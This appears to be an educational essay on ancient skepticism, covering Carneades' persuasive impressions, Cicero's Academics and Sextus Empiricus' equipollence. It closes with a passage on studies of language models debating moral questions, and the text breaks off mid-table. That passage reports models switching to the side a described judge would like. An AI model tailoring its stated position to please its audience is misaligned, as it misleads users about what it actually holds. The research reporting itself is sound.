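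Even if Carneades did speak against justice in Rome, Philus' speech is not a record of what he said. It mentions the treaties with Numantia, which were made after Carneades' visit in 155. Ferrary thinks that Cicero took the arguments from a treatise by Clitomachus rather than from a report of the Roman lectures, and Hahm finds his case convincing. John Glucker distrusts the speech's many Roman details and suspects that Cicero may have added Glaucon's arguments himself. The safest conclusion is that Academics of Carneades' time or soon after used arguments like these, and that Cicero arranged them, added Roman examples, and gave them to a Roman speaker.

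Cicero also reversed the order of the speeches. Carneades spoke for justice and then against it, while in *On the Republic* the attack comes first. Mas attributes this to the advantage of speaking last, and cites Woldemar Görler's observation that Cicero usually puts the weaker position first. Plato had used the same order in the *Republic*, where Glaucon attacks justice and Socrates spends most of the book answering him. Cicero also needed justice to win because his main speaker, Scipio, goes on to argue that a state without justice is not really a state. The reversal changes which speech the audience hears answered, but not the evidential weight of either.

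### Acting on what is persuasive

The Stoics objected that someone who assents to nothing could not act, since to act is to accept that things are a certain way. Carneades answered that people do not need certainty to act, and usually act without it. Cicero gives the example of a wise man boarding a ship. He cannot know that he will arrive, but if the voyage is only four miles, the crew is reliable, the helmsman is good and the sea is calm, it seems to him that he will get there safely, and he goes.

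Carneades distinguished between whether an impression is true, which depends on how it relates to the thing it comes from, and whether it is persuasive, which depends on how it strikes the person who has it. We cannot compare our impressions with the things themselves, but we can tell which ones persuade us. Carneades therefore took the persuasive impression, *pithanon* in Greek, as a guide to action. Cicero translated the word as *probabile*, and English translators often write "probable", though Carneades was not calculating odds.

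Sextus Empiricus, the later skeptic who gives the fullest account, describes three grades of persuasive impression. The lowest is simply persuasive. The next is persuasive and no other impression contradicts it. The highest is one that a person has also tested by checking the circumstances one at a time, such as the light, the distance and the state of his own eyes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with cross-examining a witness. How much checking is needed depends on the stakes and the time available. The first grade is enough for trivial matters, but a person should rely only on tested impressions where his happiness is concerned.

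In Sextus' example, a man enters a dark room, sees a coil on the floor, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. Then he turns round and notices that it is not moving. This suggests that it is not a snake, but snakes sometimes lie still when they are numb with cold, so he pokes it with a stick. It still does not move, and he accepts that it is a rope. He was right to jump, because he had no time to investigate and a needless jump is much less harmful than a bite.

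The first impression was persuasive but false. Prodding the object with a stick helps because a snake and a rope would probably react differently. Suppose a numb snake would stay still one time in twenty when prodded, while a rope always would. Then the object is twenty times as likely to stay still if it is a rope. Persuasiveness is a fact about the man, but such tests make it a better guide to what is on the floor.

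Testing an impression about justice is much harder than prodding a coil of rope with a stick to see whether it is a snake. Cicero treated arguing both sides as the test for philosophical opinions. On that view, someone who found Carneades convincing on both days had the impression on the first day that justice was natural and a contradictory impression on the second, so neither got past the lowest of the three grades. No ancient source applies the grades to the speeches, but this seems to be what they imply. However, a good enough speaker can give a convincing opposing speech whether or not the first speech was right, so this test doesn't help a listener judge which impression is true.

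Critics also asked how a person can recognize what resembles the truth if he can't recognize the truth itself. Cicero replies that Academics accept that some things are true and deny only that true impressions carry a mark which false ones could never have. They hold this view as persuasive, not certain. The reply shows that the position is consistent, but not that persuasive impressions are usually true. Carneades apparently believed that they are, but he could support this only by appealing to further persuasive impressions. He did acknowledge that some questions have no persuasive answer. A practised person will have an answer when asked about his duty, but will say that he does not know whether the number of the stars is odd or even.

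### Whether the wise person assents

Carneades' followers disagreed about what a person does when he goes along with a persuasive impression. Clitomachus held that a wise person never assents to anything. Cicero reports that he distinguished two ways of withholding assent. A person can refuse to accept any impression as true, or he can refuse to answer questions with yes or no. The wise person does only the first. He boards the ship and, if asked, says it will arrive, but he is following the impression without accepting it as true. Clitomachus wrote that Carneades had performed a labour worthy of Hercules by driving assent out of our minds like a fierce wild beast.

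Philo of Larissa and Metrodorus, another student of Carneades, thought that the wise person does assent, and so has opinions, but remembers that they are opinions and may be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view is appealing because someone who believes that certainty is impossible, and that he can live well without it, has little reason to reserve a special kind of acceptance for it. Carneades had defended both positions on different occasions, so each side could quote him. Cicero trusted Clitomachus, and suspected that Carneades had argued for Philo and Metrodorus' view without holding it. But even Clitomachus admitted that, on a question of ethics, he had never been able to find out what Carneades accepted.

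The two kinds of Academic would be hard to tell apart in everyday matters such as walking to the harbour, but they might differ more in a shipwreck, where a stronger man could save himself by pushing a weaker one off a plank. Pushing him off seems wrong to both. Philo's follower believes that it is wrong, while admitting that he could be mistaken. Clitomachus' follower has only an impression that he is used to following, and it would have to be a strong one to keep him from saving his own life. He also has no time to test it, even though so much of his happiness is at stake. Clitomachus might reply that people die for false beliefs as readily as for true ones, and that someone used to following good impressions may be as steady as someone who holds opinions. Sextus, a Pyrrhonist, later cited the Academics' reliance on persuasive impressions as one difference between them and his own school.

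Cicero thought that Roman legal practice supported the Academics. A witness had to say that he "thought" something had happened, even if he had seen it himself. Jurors swore to judge according to their own opinion, and in their verdict they declared only that the facts "appeared" to have occurred. Clitomachus could read this as a way to decide a case without assenting to anything, though Philo could point out that the oath mentions opinions.

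At the end of the *Academica*, Cicero's friend Catulus sides with the view that the wise person will have opinions. He says his father attributed this view to Carneades. Cicero then asks Hortensius for his view, and Hortensius laughs and answers with one Latin word, *tollendum*. It can mean that we should do away with assent, or that it was time to weigh anchor, since their boats were waiting and the wind had risen. Cicero calls this answer the true Academic verdict.

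## Sextus Empiricus: from equally strong arguments to suspended judgment

Sextus Empiricus, a Pyrrhonist and physician who probably lived in the second or early third century CE, thought that the Academics had given up looking for the truth too soon. Most of what we know about the Pyrrhonists' method comes from his books. *Outlines of Skepticism* (Sextus Empiricus, 1996), which scholars usually call *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, groups philosophers by how their search for truth turned out. Dogmatists, such as the Stoics and the followers of Aristotle, believe that they have found the truth. Carneades and other Academics, he says, assert that nobody can find it. The skeptics are still looking, and the Greek word *skeptikos* means roughly "investigator". But Cicero, himself an Academic, said that he was still looking too.

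### From conflict to calm

Sextus defines skepticism as an ability. Someone who has it can start from almost any question and go through four steps:

1. He sets conflicting appearances or thoughts against each other.
2. They seem to him equally convincing. Sextus calls this *isostheneia*, or equipollence.
3. He suspends judgment.
4. He becomes tranquil.

The skeptic can set one appearance against another, as when the same tower looks round from far away and square from close up. He can also set one thought against another. If somebody infers from the orderly movement of the stars that the gods look after the world, the skeptic replies that good people often do badly and bad people well. Finally, he can set a thought against an appearance. Snow looks white, but the philosopher Anaxagoras argued that snow is frozen water and water is dark, so snow is dark.

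According to Sextus, the first skeptics were bothered by conflicts between appearances and hoped to become tranquil by working out which appearances were true. They could not do it, so they suspended judgment, and to their surprise they became tranquil. Sextus compares them to the painter Apelles, who failed so badly at painting the foam on a horse's mouth that he gave up and threw his sponge at the picture. The sponge left a mark that looked just like foam.

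Sextus also explains why suspending judgment might calm someone. A man who believes that some things are good or bad by nature is miserable when he lacks the good ones. When he gets them, he is too excited, and then afraid of losing them. A man with no view about what is good or bad by nature does not chase or avoid anything so intensely. He still gets cold and thirsty, but he does not also believe that being cold is bad by nature. Sextus thinks this belief can hurt more than the cold, and he supports this by observing that patients sometimes bear an operation while the people watching faint.

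This is believable about some kinds of worry, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) reports that several modern scholars doubt it works in general. Gisela Striker points out that being at peace partly involves thinking that you have, or can easily get, whatever good things you need, and the skeptic does not think this. Myles Burnyeat argued that a person who still expects an answer will not be at peace until he is satisfied that there is none to be found, which is what Sextus criticizes the Academics for asserting. One possible reply is that a skeptic who has failed to find answers many times may have stopped expecting them, without holding a theory that there are none. Machuca points out in *Does Pyrrhonism Have Practical or Epistemic Value?* that people differ. Some mathematicians seem to be distressed by a paradox they cannot solve, while others who care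 about it just as much are not.

The story of Apelles raises another difficulty. Apelles succeeded by accident, but a skeptic who has learned that peace follows when the arguments balance has a reason to want them to balance. Sextus says that he studies natural science in order to set an equal statement against every statement, and for the sake of tranquillity. Scholars disagree about whether this is still a search for truth. Svavar Svavarsson suggests that the skeptic's methods aim at the truth even though his motive for using them is different, as a person may play chess to relax but must still try to win. The comparison helps only if the skeptic really tries to find the truth and would accept an answer that upset him.

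### Equally convincing to whom

Equipollence concerns how persuasive conflicting arguments appear to someone, not how much evidence supports them. Sextus defines it as equality in credibility, so that neither of two conflicting accounts comes first "as being more credible". Machuca (2021) points out in *Is Pyrrhonian Suspension Incompatible with Doubt?* that Sextus elsewhere describes it as equality in what appears persuasive "to us". The Greek adjective there is *pithanon*, the word Carneades used for his persuasive impressions. When Sextus uses the slogan that every argument has an equal argument opposed to it, he explains that he means every argument he has examined, and that the opposing one *appears* equal to him.

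Two arguments can be equally persuasive to someone and still have very different evidential weight. Suppose that two witnesses contradict each other about whether a man was at the harbour. One of them is right nine times in ten about such things and the other six times in ten, but they speak with the same confidence and the juror knows nothing about their records. He finds them equally convincing. Someone who did know their records, and had no other information, would calculate

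(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6

and conclude that the first witness was six times as likely to be right as the second. The juror is not lying or confused when he says that the two seem equal to him, but he would be wrong to infer that there is nothing to choose between them.

Sextus could accept all of this, because he reports only how the arguments strike him. But it limits what others can learn from his report. If Sextus says that two arguments about the gods seem equally strong to him, we learn something about him, but we learn something about the arguments only if he is a good judge of them.

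### Arguments that nobody has found yet

Sextus also has a reply to arguments that a skeptic can't answer. He tells his opponent that before the founder of the opponent's school was born, the argument for its doctrine did not yet appear sound, "although it really was". In the same way, there may be a sound argument against the doctrine that nobody has discovered yet. So the skeptic should not assent yet, however strong the argument seems.

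The comparison is clever because the opponent already believes that his school discovered something true. It is also a good warning that an argument no one can answer now may be answered later. Aristotle argued from the motion of a thrown stone that the earth stands still, and it took many centuries to find a satisfactory answer.

But although the possibility of an answer is a reason to be less sure, it is usually not a reason to regard the question as balanced. Suppose a historian found that one in five arguments that had once looked unanswerable had a false conclusion. Someone who met a new argument of this sort, and knew nothing else about the subject, should then be about 80 percent confident in its conclusion. Somebody may also discover a better argument for the doctrine, or a flaw in a future objection to it.

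Sextus' reply also fits awkwardly with his own account of how people come to suspend judgment. He needs the two sides to seem equally convincing, but most people find an argument in front of them more convincing than the mere possibility of a counterargument. The word "yet" suggests that he meant the reply partly as a way to withhold assent while he looked for an actual counterargument. Used alone, the reply works equally well against good and bad arguments, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

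### Marrying a sister

Sextus collected ten standard ways of producing oppositions, which scholars call modes. In the tenth, which deals with ethics, the skeptic can set a rule of conduct, custom, law, myth or philosopher's doctrine against another of the same kind or of a different kind. Harland (2022), in *Mediterranean peoples*, prints most of the examples, including a much longer collection from the last book of the *Outlines*. Many are similar to those used earlier in the *Dissoi Logoi* and by Philus, such as tattooed children, long flowery robes and peoples who admire bandits. Sextus returns several times to the example of marriage between brother and sister.

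Suppose that a Greek says it is wrong for a man to marry his sister, and that his reason is that the law forbids it and everybody finds it shameful. Sextus answers that Egyptians marry their sisters. We can write out the two arguments as follows:

- People here think that marrying a sister is wrong. Therefore it is wrong.
- People in Egypt think that marrying a sister is acceptable. Therefore it is acceptable.

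The premises don't conflict, as we saw with the girls exercising naked in Sparta. The conclusions do, because each speaker infers what is so from what some people think. Benjamin Morison, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Sextus, thinks the modes are tools for building pairs of arguments like this. Both arguments use the same inference, so someone who accepts it in the first can hardly object when an Egyptian makes it in the second. On an older interpretation, the skeptic also has to assert that neither side is preferable and then conclude that he ought to suspend judgment. Morison objects that this would be a doctrine of the kind a skeptic avoids, and that suspension happens to the skeptic and isn't something he deduces.

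The Greek may try to break the tie by saying that Greeks are more civilized than Egyptians, but Sextus can quote Greeks on the other side. Homer calls Hera the wife and sister of Zeus. Chrysippus, the most important Stoic after the founder, wrote a book about the ideal state in which he approved of brothers having children with their sisters. The Greek might instead appeal to the majority of mankind. In another mode, Sextus calls this kind of appeal childish, because nobody can visit all the nations and count (*Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, translated by Mary Mills Patrick, 1899). If the Greek says that he and his friends are the better judges, Sextus replies that they are parties to the dispute.

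If the Greek then offers a proof, Sextus can use a shorter set of modes, which another ancient writer credits to a skeptic called Agrippa. Sextus asks what supports the proof, and then what supports that. The Greek must either keep giving new reasons forever, rely on something he was trying to prove, or stop at an assumption. In the last case, the skeptic can assume the opposite.

If this works, the Greek suspends judgment about whether marrying a sister is wrong *by nature*, apart from what any particular people think of it. Sextus says we can still report how a thing appears according to a particular law or custom. So the Greek still knows that the law forbids the marriage, he may still find the idea disgusting, and he still won't marry his sister.

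The opposition works against the Greek's first argument, but that argument was poor. He could have said that such marriages produce sick children or that they make it hard for a girl to refuse her brother. Egyptians' approval of the practice is a weak reply to either point, so Sextus would need a better one, perhaps evidence that the children were healthy. Setting one custom against another balances only the part of a moral opinion that rests on custom.

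The accuracy of these reports also matters more than Sextus suggests. Harland warns that many of the reports about foreigners, especially those about incest, human sacrifice and eating human flesh, may have little to do with what these peoples did. The Egyptian example is better supported than most, since census returns from Roman Egypt list many couples who appear to be brother and sister. A false report can make two customs seem equally respectable just as well as a true one can, but it has no weight as evidence.

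Some of the examples are much harder to balance. Sextus says that a Scythian people sacrificed strangers to Artemis, while "we" forbid killing anyone at an altar. Few readers will feel equally drawn to both sides. Sextus tries to make the two sides more equal by pointing out that Spartans whipped themselves over an altar until it ran with blood, and that crowds cheered gladiators for killing although the law punished homicide. A reader can understand all this and still think it is wrong to sacrifice strangers, in which case the skeptic's ability has not worked on her.

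Sextus also has a reply for cases in which everyone seems to agree. If we had never heard about the Egyptians, he says, we would have claimed that all peoples forbid a man to marry his sister, and we would have been wrong. Likewise, people we do not know about may disagree with us on any other point. This argument resembles the one from undiscovered counterarguments, with undiscovered peoples in place of future philosophers, and it has the same weakness.

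### A verdict that nothing is good or bad

In the same book of the *Outlines*, Sextus uses disagreement in a second way. His argument resembles the one that Philus made about justice, but it covers everything good and bad:

1. Whatever is good or bad by nature affects everyone as good or bad.
2. Nothing affects everyone in this way, since people disagree about all of it.
3. So nothing is good or bad by nature.

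The first premise is doubtful, and one of Sextus' own stories counts against it. He mentions an old woman in Attica who swallowed a large dose of hemlock and came to no harm. If the story is true, hemlock doesn't affect everybody alike, but it is still poisonous. The conclusion is a bigger problem for a skeptic, because anyone who accepts it has a definite opinion about good and bad, just as a Stoic does.

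In the *Outlines*, Sextus corrects this within a few lines. He says the examples show that customs are matters of convention, then says the skeptic suspends judgment about whether anything is good or bad by nature. He corrects himself much less in *Against the Ethicists*, a separate book on the same subject. There he writes that a man will be free of trouble through "his thinking nothing good or bad by nature", and that we will live peacefully once reason has established this. Richard Bett, who translated the book, points out that Sextus comes close to telling the skeptic to accept the negative conclusion.

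Morison's solution is that Sextus supplies only half of the opposition. Readers already believe that some things are good by nature, and know the Stoics' arguments for it. The skeptic needs equally convincing arguments that nothing is good by nature, and once he has them he will suspend judgment and be at peace. This fits what Sextus says elsewhere, including in his other long works, where he often gives only the arguments against a doctrine and then says that the result is suspension of judgment. But the sentence about what the man *thinks* is hard to read this way, because Sextus says the thought itself makes him calm.

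A physician could also easily have made this mistake. According to Sextus, people are upset because they believe that certain things are good or bad. Convincing them that nothing is good or bad removes this belief as completely as suspending judgment does, so either treatment should calm them. The first leaves them believing that nothing is good or bad, which a patient might not mind, but Sextus claims that a skeptic has not reached a verdict.

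### Strong medicine and weak medicine

Sextus ends the *Outlines* with a short chapter on why skeptics sometimes use weak arguments on purpose. Machuca (2009), in *Argumentative Persuasiveness in Ancient Pyrrhonism*, translates it in full. Sextus says the skeptic is a philanthropist who wants to cure dogmatists of their conceit and rashness as far as he can. Just as doctors match the strength of a remedy to the severity of the illness, the skeptic uses weighty arguments on people with a severe case of rashness and arguments that appear weaker on mild cases, because these are often enough.

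Scholars disagree about how bad the weak arguments are. Alan Bailey thinks Sextus is admitting that a skeptic will use arguments he himself considers fallacious. Jonathan Barnes disagrees, and compares the skeptic to someone teaching a theorem of Euclid, who has to choose premises that the student accepts but can still choose true ones. Machuca rejects both views, because a skeptic has no beliefs about whether his premises are true or his arguments valid. He uses them because his patient accepts them, and the only quality of an argument that Sextus mentions in the chapter is how well it cures.

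Machuca seems to be right about the chapter. Barnes' teacher believes the theorem and wants the student to see why it is true, whereas the skeptic wants the patient to stop being sure. But this means the skeptic matches the strength of his arguments to the patient's confidence, regardless of whether the patient is right. He uses his strongest arguments against a true belief held with great confidence and weak ones against a false belief that is only half held.

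A patient who was mildly convinced that the gods look after the world might discover that a skeptic chose an argument because it was just persuasive enough to unsettle him. He would then have a reason to reopen the question and ask for the best case on each side. Losing confidence may have made him calmer, but he learned hardly anything about the gods from it. A deliberately weak argument may be useful to a doctor, but it is no use to someone who wants to find out the truth.

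### Cause or requirement

The most important dispute about Sextus' method concerns the step from equipollence to suspension. Machuca, in the 2021 paper, treats this step as a psychological effect. When two arguments strike a skeptic as equally convincing, his intellect comes to a standstill, and he couldn't form a belief even if he wanted to. Other scholars, including Casey Perin, think the skeptic suspends judgment because reason requires it. The principle would be that if conflicting views on a question strike you as equally credible, you ought not to believe either.

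Sextus' words give some support to both readings. He defines suspension as a standstill and calls it a *pathos*, the word he also uses for hunger and cold, which people don't decide to feel because reason requires it. But he also says that we *should* not yet assent to an argument we can't answer, and he ends several of the modes by saying that we must suspend judgment. A defender of the causal reading can take this "must" as in "I must sneeze", though that works better in some passages than in others.

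Machuca's stronger argument is that a skeptic who believed that reason requires him to suspend judgment would be inconsistent, because he would hold a belief about reason. He could presumably find an equally convincing argument against that belief. Machuca therefore thinks that people at first suspend judgment because they accept such a principle, but that a full skeptic has suspended judgment about the principle too. He continues out of habit, because of his education or the way his mind works.

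Suppose a non-skeptic has read about whether it is wrong to eat animals and finds the two sides equally convincing. On the causal reading, Sextus can tell her only what has happened to him and others in that position. If she still believes that it is wrong, her mind works differently from his, and he has no grounds for calling this a mistake. She might even prefer not to acquire his ability, as someone might avoid a calming drug.

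On the rational reading, if she accepts the principle, she ought to give up her opinion about eating animals and do the same wherever the arguments strike her as equal, including on questions she cares about more. She can also question the principle, since it requires only that the arguments *strike* her as equal. The juror at the harbour would satisfy it, and so would the patient who received a weak argument, even after he had learned why he was given it. Under a more careful principle, she ought to suspend judgment when she has good reason to think that the evidence is balanced. That is much easier to accept, but then the feeling that two arguments are equally convincing is only a sign that the evidence may be balanced, and she has to ask how reliable that sign is.

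The causal reading probably describes Sextus better, since it lets him keep his promise not to assert anything. It also makes his skepticism much less of a challenge to people who hold opinions, because only the rational reading gives them a reason to change their minds. But Sextus could not consistently defend that reason as true.

### Whether "equal" is already a judgment

On both readings, the skeptic has to notice that two arguments are equally strong. Critics object that this is itself a judgment, so a skeptic who suspends judgment on this basis has not suspended all his judgments. Alican (2017), in *No More This than That*, separates two versions of the objection. In the conceptual version, the skeptic contradicts himself by affirming that the arguments are equal while claiming to affirm nothing. In the practical version, the skeptic's position may be logically consistent, but human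 beings can't weigh arguments carefully and find them equal without believing that they are.

Alican defends the skeptic against both objections. In reply to the conceptual one, he argues that suspension is the skeptic's natural reaction to the impression that the arguments are equal, not a conclusion drawn from the premise that they are. In reply to the practical one, he argues that someone who says "no more this than that" is also admitting that he can't decide, and that any assent he gives is forced on him while he is stuck. Alican thinks the remaining disagreement is over whether we find arguments equal by reasoning or simply have the impression that they are, and that a critic who preferred the first answer would still not have shown that the skeptic is inconsistent.

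This seems a good defence of any single case. I may be unable to tell which of two grey cloths is darker without having a theory of colour or believing that they are exactly the same shade. If somebody asks, I can truthfully say that I can't tell. A critic may insist that I now believe something, namely that I can't tell, but this would be a very modest belief, and some interpreters of Sextus allow him beliefs about how things appear to him.

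The defence is weaker when Sextus' investigations keep having the same result. Alican acknowledges that critics are suspicious of this, and stresses that the skeptic takes each question separately and doesn't claim in advance that all arguments are equal. But an investigator who took each question separately would expect the arguments on some questions to be unequal. Sextus' results are less surprising given that skepticism is an ability to produce oppositions. A skeptic who finds one side stronger looks for something to add to the other. If he keeps adding to the weaker side until the two are equal, their equality doesn't show that the arguments he started with were equally strong.

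A skeptic can say without contradicting himself that the arguments on both sides seem equally strong to him. Before another person takes his report as a sign that the evidence is balanced, she should ask how he reached it. His failure to find a stronger side would be better evidence of balance if he had tried as hard to find one as he had to find a balance.

### How a skeptic gets through the day

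The oldest objection to suspending judgment is that nobody could live that way, and in *Against the Ethicists* Sextus reports a version he had heard himself. According to this objection, life consists of choosing some things and avoiding others, so a skeptic who does neither lives like a plant, and one who does choose contradicts himself. Suppose a tyrant threatens to torture a skeptic unless he does something unspeakable. The skeptic either refuses and accepts death or obeys to escape the pain. Either way, he has chosen one thing and avoided another, like anyone who believes that some things really are better than others.

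The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the objection its best-known modern form in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). If everybody steadily followed the Pyrrhonists' principles, he wrote, people would stop talking and acting and sit in a stupor until they starved. He did not fear this would happen, because "Nature is always too strong for principle." He thought a Pyrrhonist might briefly confuse himself and others with his arguments, but the first trivial event in his life would have him thinking and acting like people who have never studied philosophy.

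Sextus answers that a skeptic lives by appearances and does not need to decide whether things really are as they appear. He says four parts of ordinary life guide the skeptic. The skeptic is naturally able to perceive and think. Hunger drives him to food and thirst to drink. He follows inherited laws and customs in accepting that piety is good and impiety bad. And he has learned a trade, so he is not idle. Carneades had taken persuasive impressions as his guide, while Sextus says the skeptic simply goes along with what he can't help feeling and with what people around him do.

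Sextus has an answer to the objection that a skeptic would starve. Like Hume, he thinks nature will make the skeptic eat. They disagree about whether nature must restore the skeptic's beliefs to do so, and interpreters disagree about what Sextus would say. Michael Frede argued that a skeptic has plenty of ordinary beliefs and gives up only those he would hold on the strength of arguments. A carpenter's apprentice, for example, may believe that a joint should go a certain way because his teacher does it that way, without having any theory of joints. Barnes and Burnyeat thought that the skeptic has no beliefs about how things are, and that hunger and habit move him without them. The translations reflect the dispute. Where Sextus describes how skeptics follow the ordinary rules of life, Mates has "without beliefs" and the version that Harland prints has "undogmatically".

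If Frede is right, the man who did not marry his sister may still believe that marrying her is wrong, as he learned at home, and has suspended judgment only about whether arguments can show it. That position is calmer and less radical than the one the *Outlines* seems to describe. If Barnes and Burnyeat are right, he no longer has any belief about whether it is wrong. He avoids the marriage because it appears shameful to him and because people in his community don't marry their sisters.

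The case of the tyrant is harder, because the worry is that the skeptic will act badly. Sextus says that he will "perhaps" choose one course and avoid the other, following the idea of right and wrong in his ancestral laws and customs. He adds that the skeptic will bear the torture better than a dogmatist, since he won't also believe that his suffering is bad by nature. This answer removes the contradiction, because acting on one's upbringing doesn't require a theory of what is good. But it makes the skeptic's behaviour depend on where he grew up. He will probably follow his people's customs toward strangers, whether they protect them or sacrifice them to Artemis.

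A dogmatist's behaviour also depends heavily on his upbringing, and firm beliefs about justice do not always make people kind. Cleon, for example, was sure that the men of Mytilene deserved to die. A skeptic who suspends judgment about whether a massacre is just lacks one of the usual reasons for voting for it, but he also lacks the belief that it is unjust. Even if he pities the victims, the custom of obeying the assembly may push him towards supporting it.

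Customs do not always make it clear what to do, either. Sextus mentions that the law punishes homicide while gladiators win praise for it, and that it forbids striking free men while athletes receive crowns for doing so. He collects such conflicts in order to suspend judgment, but he relies on the same laws and customs when he acts. In most situations, a person who grew up with them knows which one applies without thinking about it. A tyrant's order is an unusual case, in which the skeptic may find that one custom requires him to obey rulers and another to protect his friends. He could not settle the conflict by appealing to what is just by nature, and would have to wait and see which custom had the stronger hold on him.

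## Language models arguing both sides of moral questions

A language model can write the arguments for both sides of a moral question, whereas a Pyrrhonist had to build up the weaker one himself. Two essays can be equally long and careful and still differ in how many readers they convince, so whether the model's two cases balance depends on who compares them and how.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, including arguments for most positions, and then train it to follow instructions. The text a user gives the model, called the prompt, therefore determines which side it argues. A user who asks for a case for eating meat can change "for" to "against" in a new conversation and get the opposite case from the same model.

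Experimenters often use stricter prompts. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told each model which answer to defend, that winning was its main objective, and that it was not allowed to concede.

Another way to get opposed arguments is to describe a character for the model to play. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave four models 500 combinations of age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. The characters judged 131 everyday disputes on which human raters had split evenly, and pairs who disagreed then debated. Politics and personality most affected whom a character blamed. On a scale from 1 (blame the narrator) to 5 (blame the others), the human average was 3, but with three of the four models every group of characters averaged below 3. GPT-4o averaged 2.86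 even without a character. Models can therefore lean slightly to one side of a question that divides people evenly.

### Which side a model already favours

Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether models argue better for positions they already favour. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Two hundred were dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection, fifty were moral dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and fifty were contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

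The researchers put each question five times to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had to take a clear side in at most fifty words, and a model's most frequent answer counted as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145.

A "belief" in this experiment is just an answer the model keeps giving when the question is repeated and reworded. Carro and colleagues admit that this method is relatively weak, but it does establish which side the model holds before any debate starts.

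Dropping more than half of the questions matters more. A model whose answer changes with the wording may have no real preference, so the experiment left out the questions on which the model's arguments for the two sides were most likely to be equally strong. Some of the remaining questions are not hard, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have or whether a judge should take a bribe.

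### The debates

Every pair of models debated every question, and each model had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, neither model saw the other's argument for the current round, and each model argued both sides in turn. In sequential debates, the second model read the first one's latest argument before replying. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then read the transcript and decided which answer was right. The researchers also tried a format with no opponent, in which one model made its case and answered the judge's questions.

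Before the sequential debates and the sessions without an opponent, one model could choose its side. The prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own answer, such as a vindictive person who approved of vigilantes. All four models often switched to the side this judge would probably like, but they rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. The real judge had no such outlook and had instructions to be objective.

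Speaking order also mattered in the sequential debates, where the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings. Cicero had the defender of justice speak last, which may have given that side a similar advantage.

The models' skill also affected the results. In simultaneous debates, o3 won 80 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69 percent against GPT-4o and 61 percent against Claude Sonnet 4, although each pair argued both sides of every question.

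All four models did better when they defended their own answers. Carro and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. The probability that a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 50 points means winning about 57 percent of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64 percent. The researchers treated each model as two players, one arguing for the model's own answer and one arguing against it, and the first player always had the higher rating. They plot these gaps in a chart but don't give them as numbers. For scale, the best and worst models overall were 199 points apart in the simultaneous debates. In the sequential debates, the gap between a model's two players was relatively small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and much larger for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as good as o3 when it defended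 its own answers, and finished well behind overall because it did worse on the other side.

### Better written and less convincing

The researchers also asked GPT-5 to compare single arguments. Each pair came from the same model on the same question, one for the model's own answer and one against it, and GPT-5 was not told which was which. It more often judged the argument against the model's own answer to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

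This preference was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001 on all three criteria), but it was not necessarily large. If each of the four models supplied three pairs for each of the 145 questions, GPT-5 made 1,740 comparisons on each criterion, enough for a 55 to 45 split to reach that p-value. When GPT-5 had to choose the less aggressive argument, it picked the one for the model's own answer about 54 percent of the time.

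The two results are compatible because the judges had different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku read a whole debate and decided which answer was right, while GPT-5 read two passages and decided which was clearer or more relevant. An argument for taking a bribe can be very clear without persuading anyone to take one. Carro and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation, that lying is hard work for people and leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories. They say it is unclear how far this applies to machines.

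A simpler explanation may be that the judge often agreed with one side before the debate started. In the simultaneous debates, it gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5 percent went to the same answer, whichever models were arguing. Coin flips would produce an average majority of about 58 percent. Carro and colleagues also think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If a judge starts out five to one in favour of refusing the bribe, and the arguments favour taking it by two to one, the judge should still favour refusing by five to two, so the side with the worse arguments wins.

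The main result would also be weaker if the debaters and the judge mostly shared the same moral views. A model defending its own answer would then usually be defending the judge's answer too, and could win without arguing any better than usual. Having each model argue both sides makes the contest between models fair, but it doesn't separate the effect of a model's own conviction from the effect of the judge's agreement. To separate them, the experimenters would need questions on which the debaters and the judge disagree.

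Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, found a similar pattern in five models and on a wider range of divisive questions. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, with neutrality as an explicit option. They were much more likely to take a side when they judged two opposing answers, even though they could declare a tie. Models judging debates tended to keep their initial stance regardless of which models were debating. A user who gets a neutral answer from a model might therefore see the same model pick a winner when given a case for each side.

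### Practice in arguing

In October 2026 three researchers at Google DeepMind tested a hope like Aristotle's, that a model which learns to argue better will also judge better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model as follows:

1. A larger model extracted conflicts of duty from four classic novels. A logic program checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed.
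2. The small model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. There were five theories, so this made 780 tasks.
3. The same model compared its eight answers two at a time, in both orders, and chose the better argued one. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. Training made the model more likely to write answers like the winners.

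The model was a reasonable judge of arguments to begin with. On pairs that people had written, it agreed with human raters 78.5 percent of the time, excluding pairs on which it gave no consistent preference. Agreement rose to 93.3 percent where the raters' preference was strongest.

Training made the model's answers sound more decisive. They contained more words like "must" and "should" and fewer like "because" and "though". The researchers then gave the model moral tests that it had not trained on:

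| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
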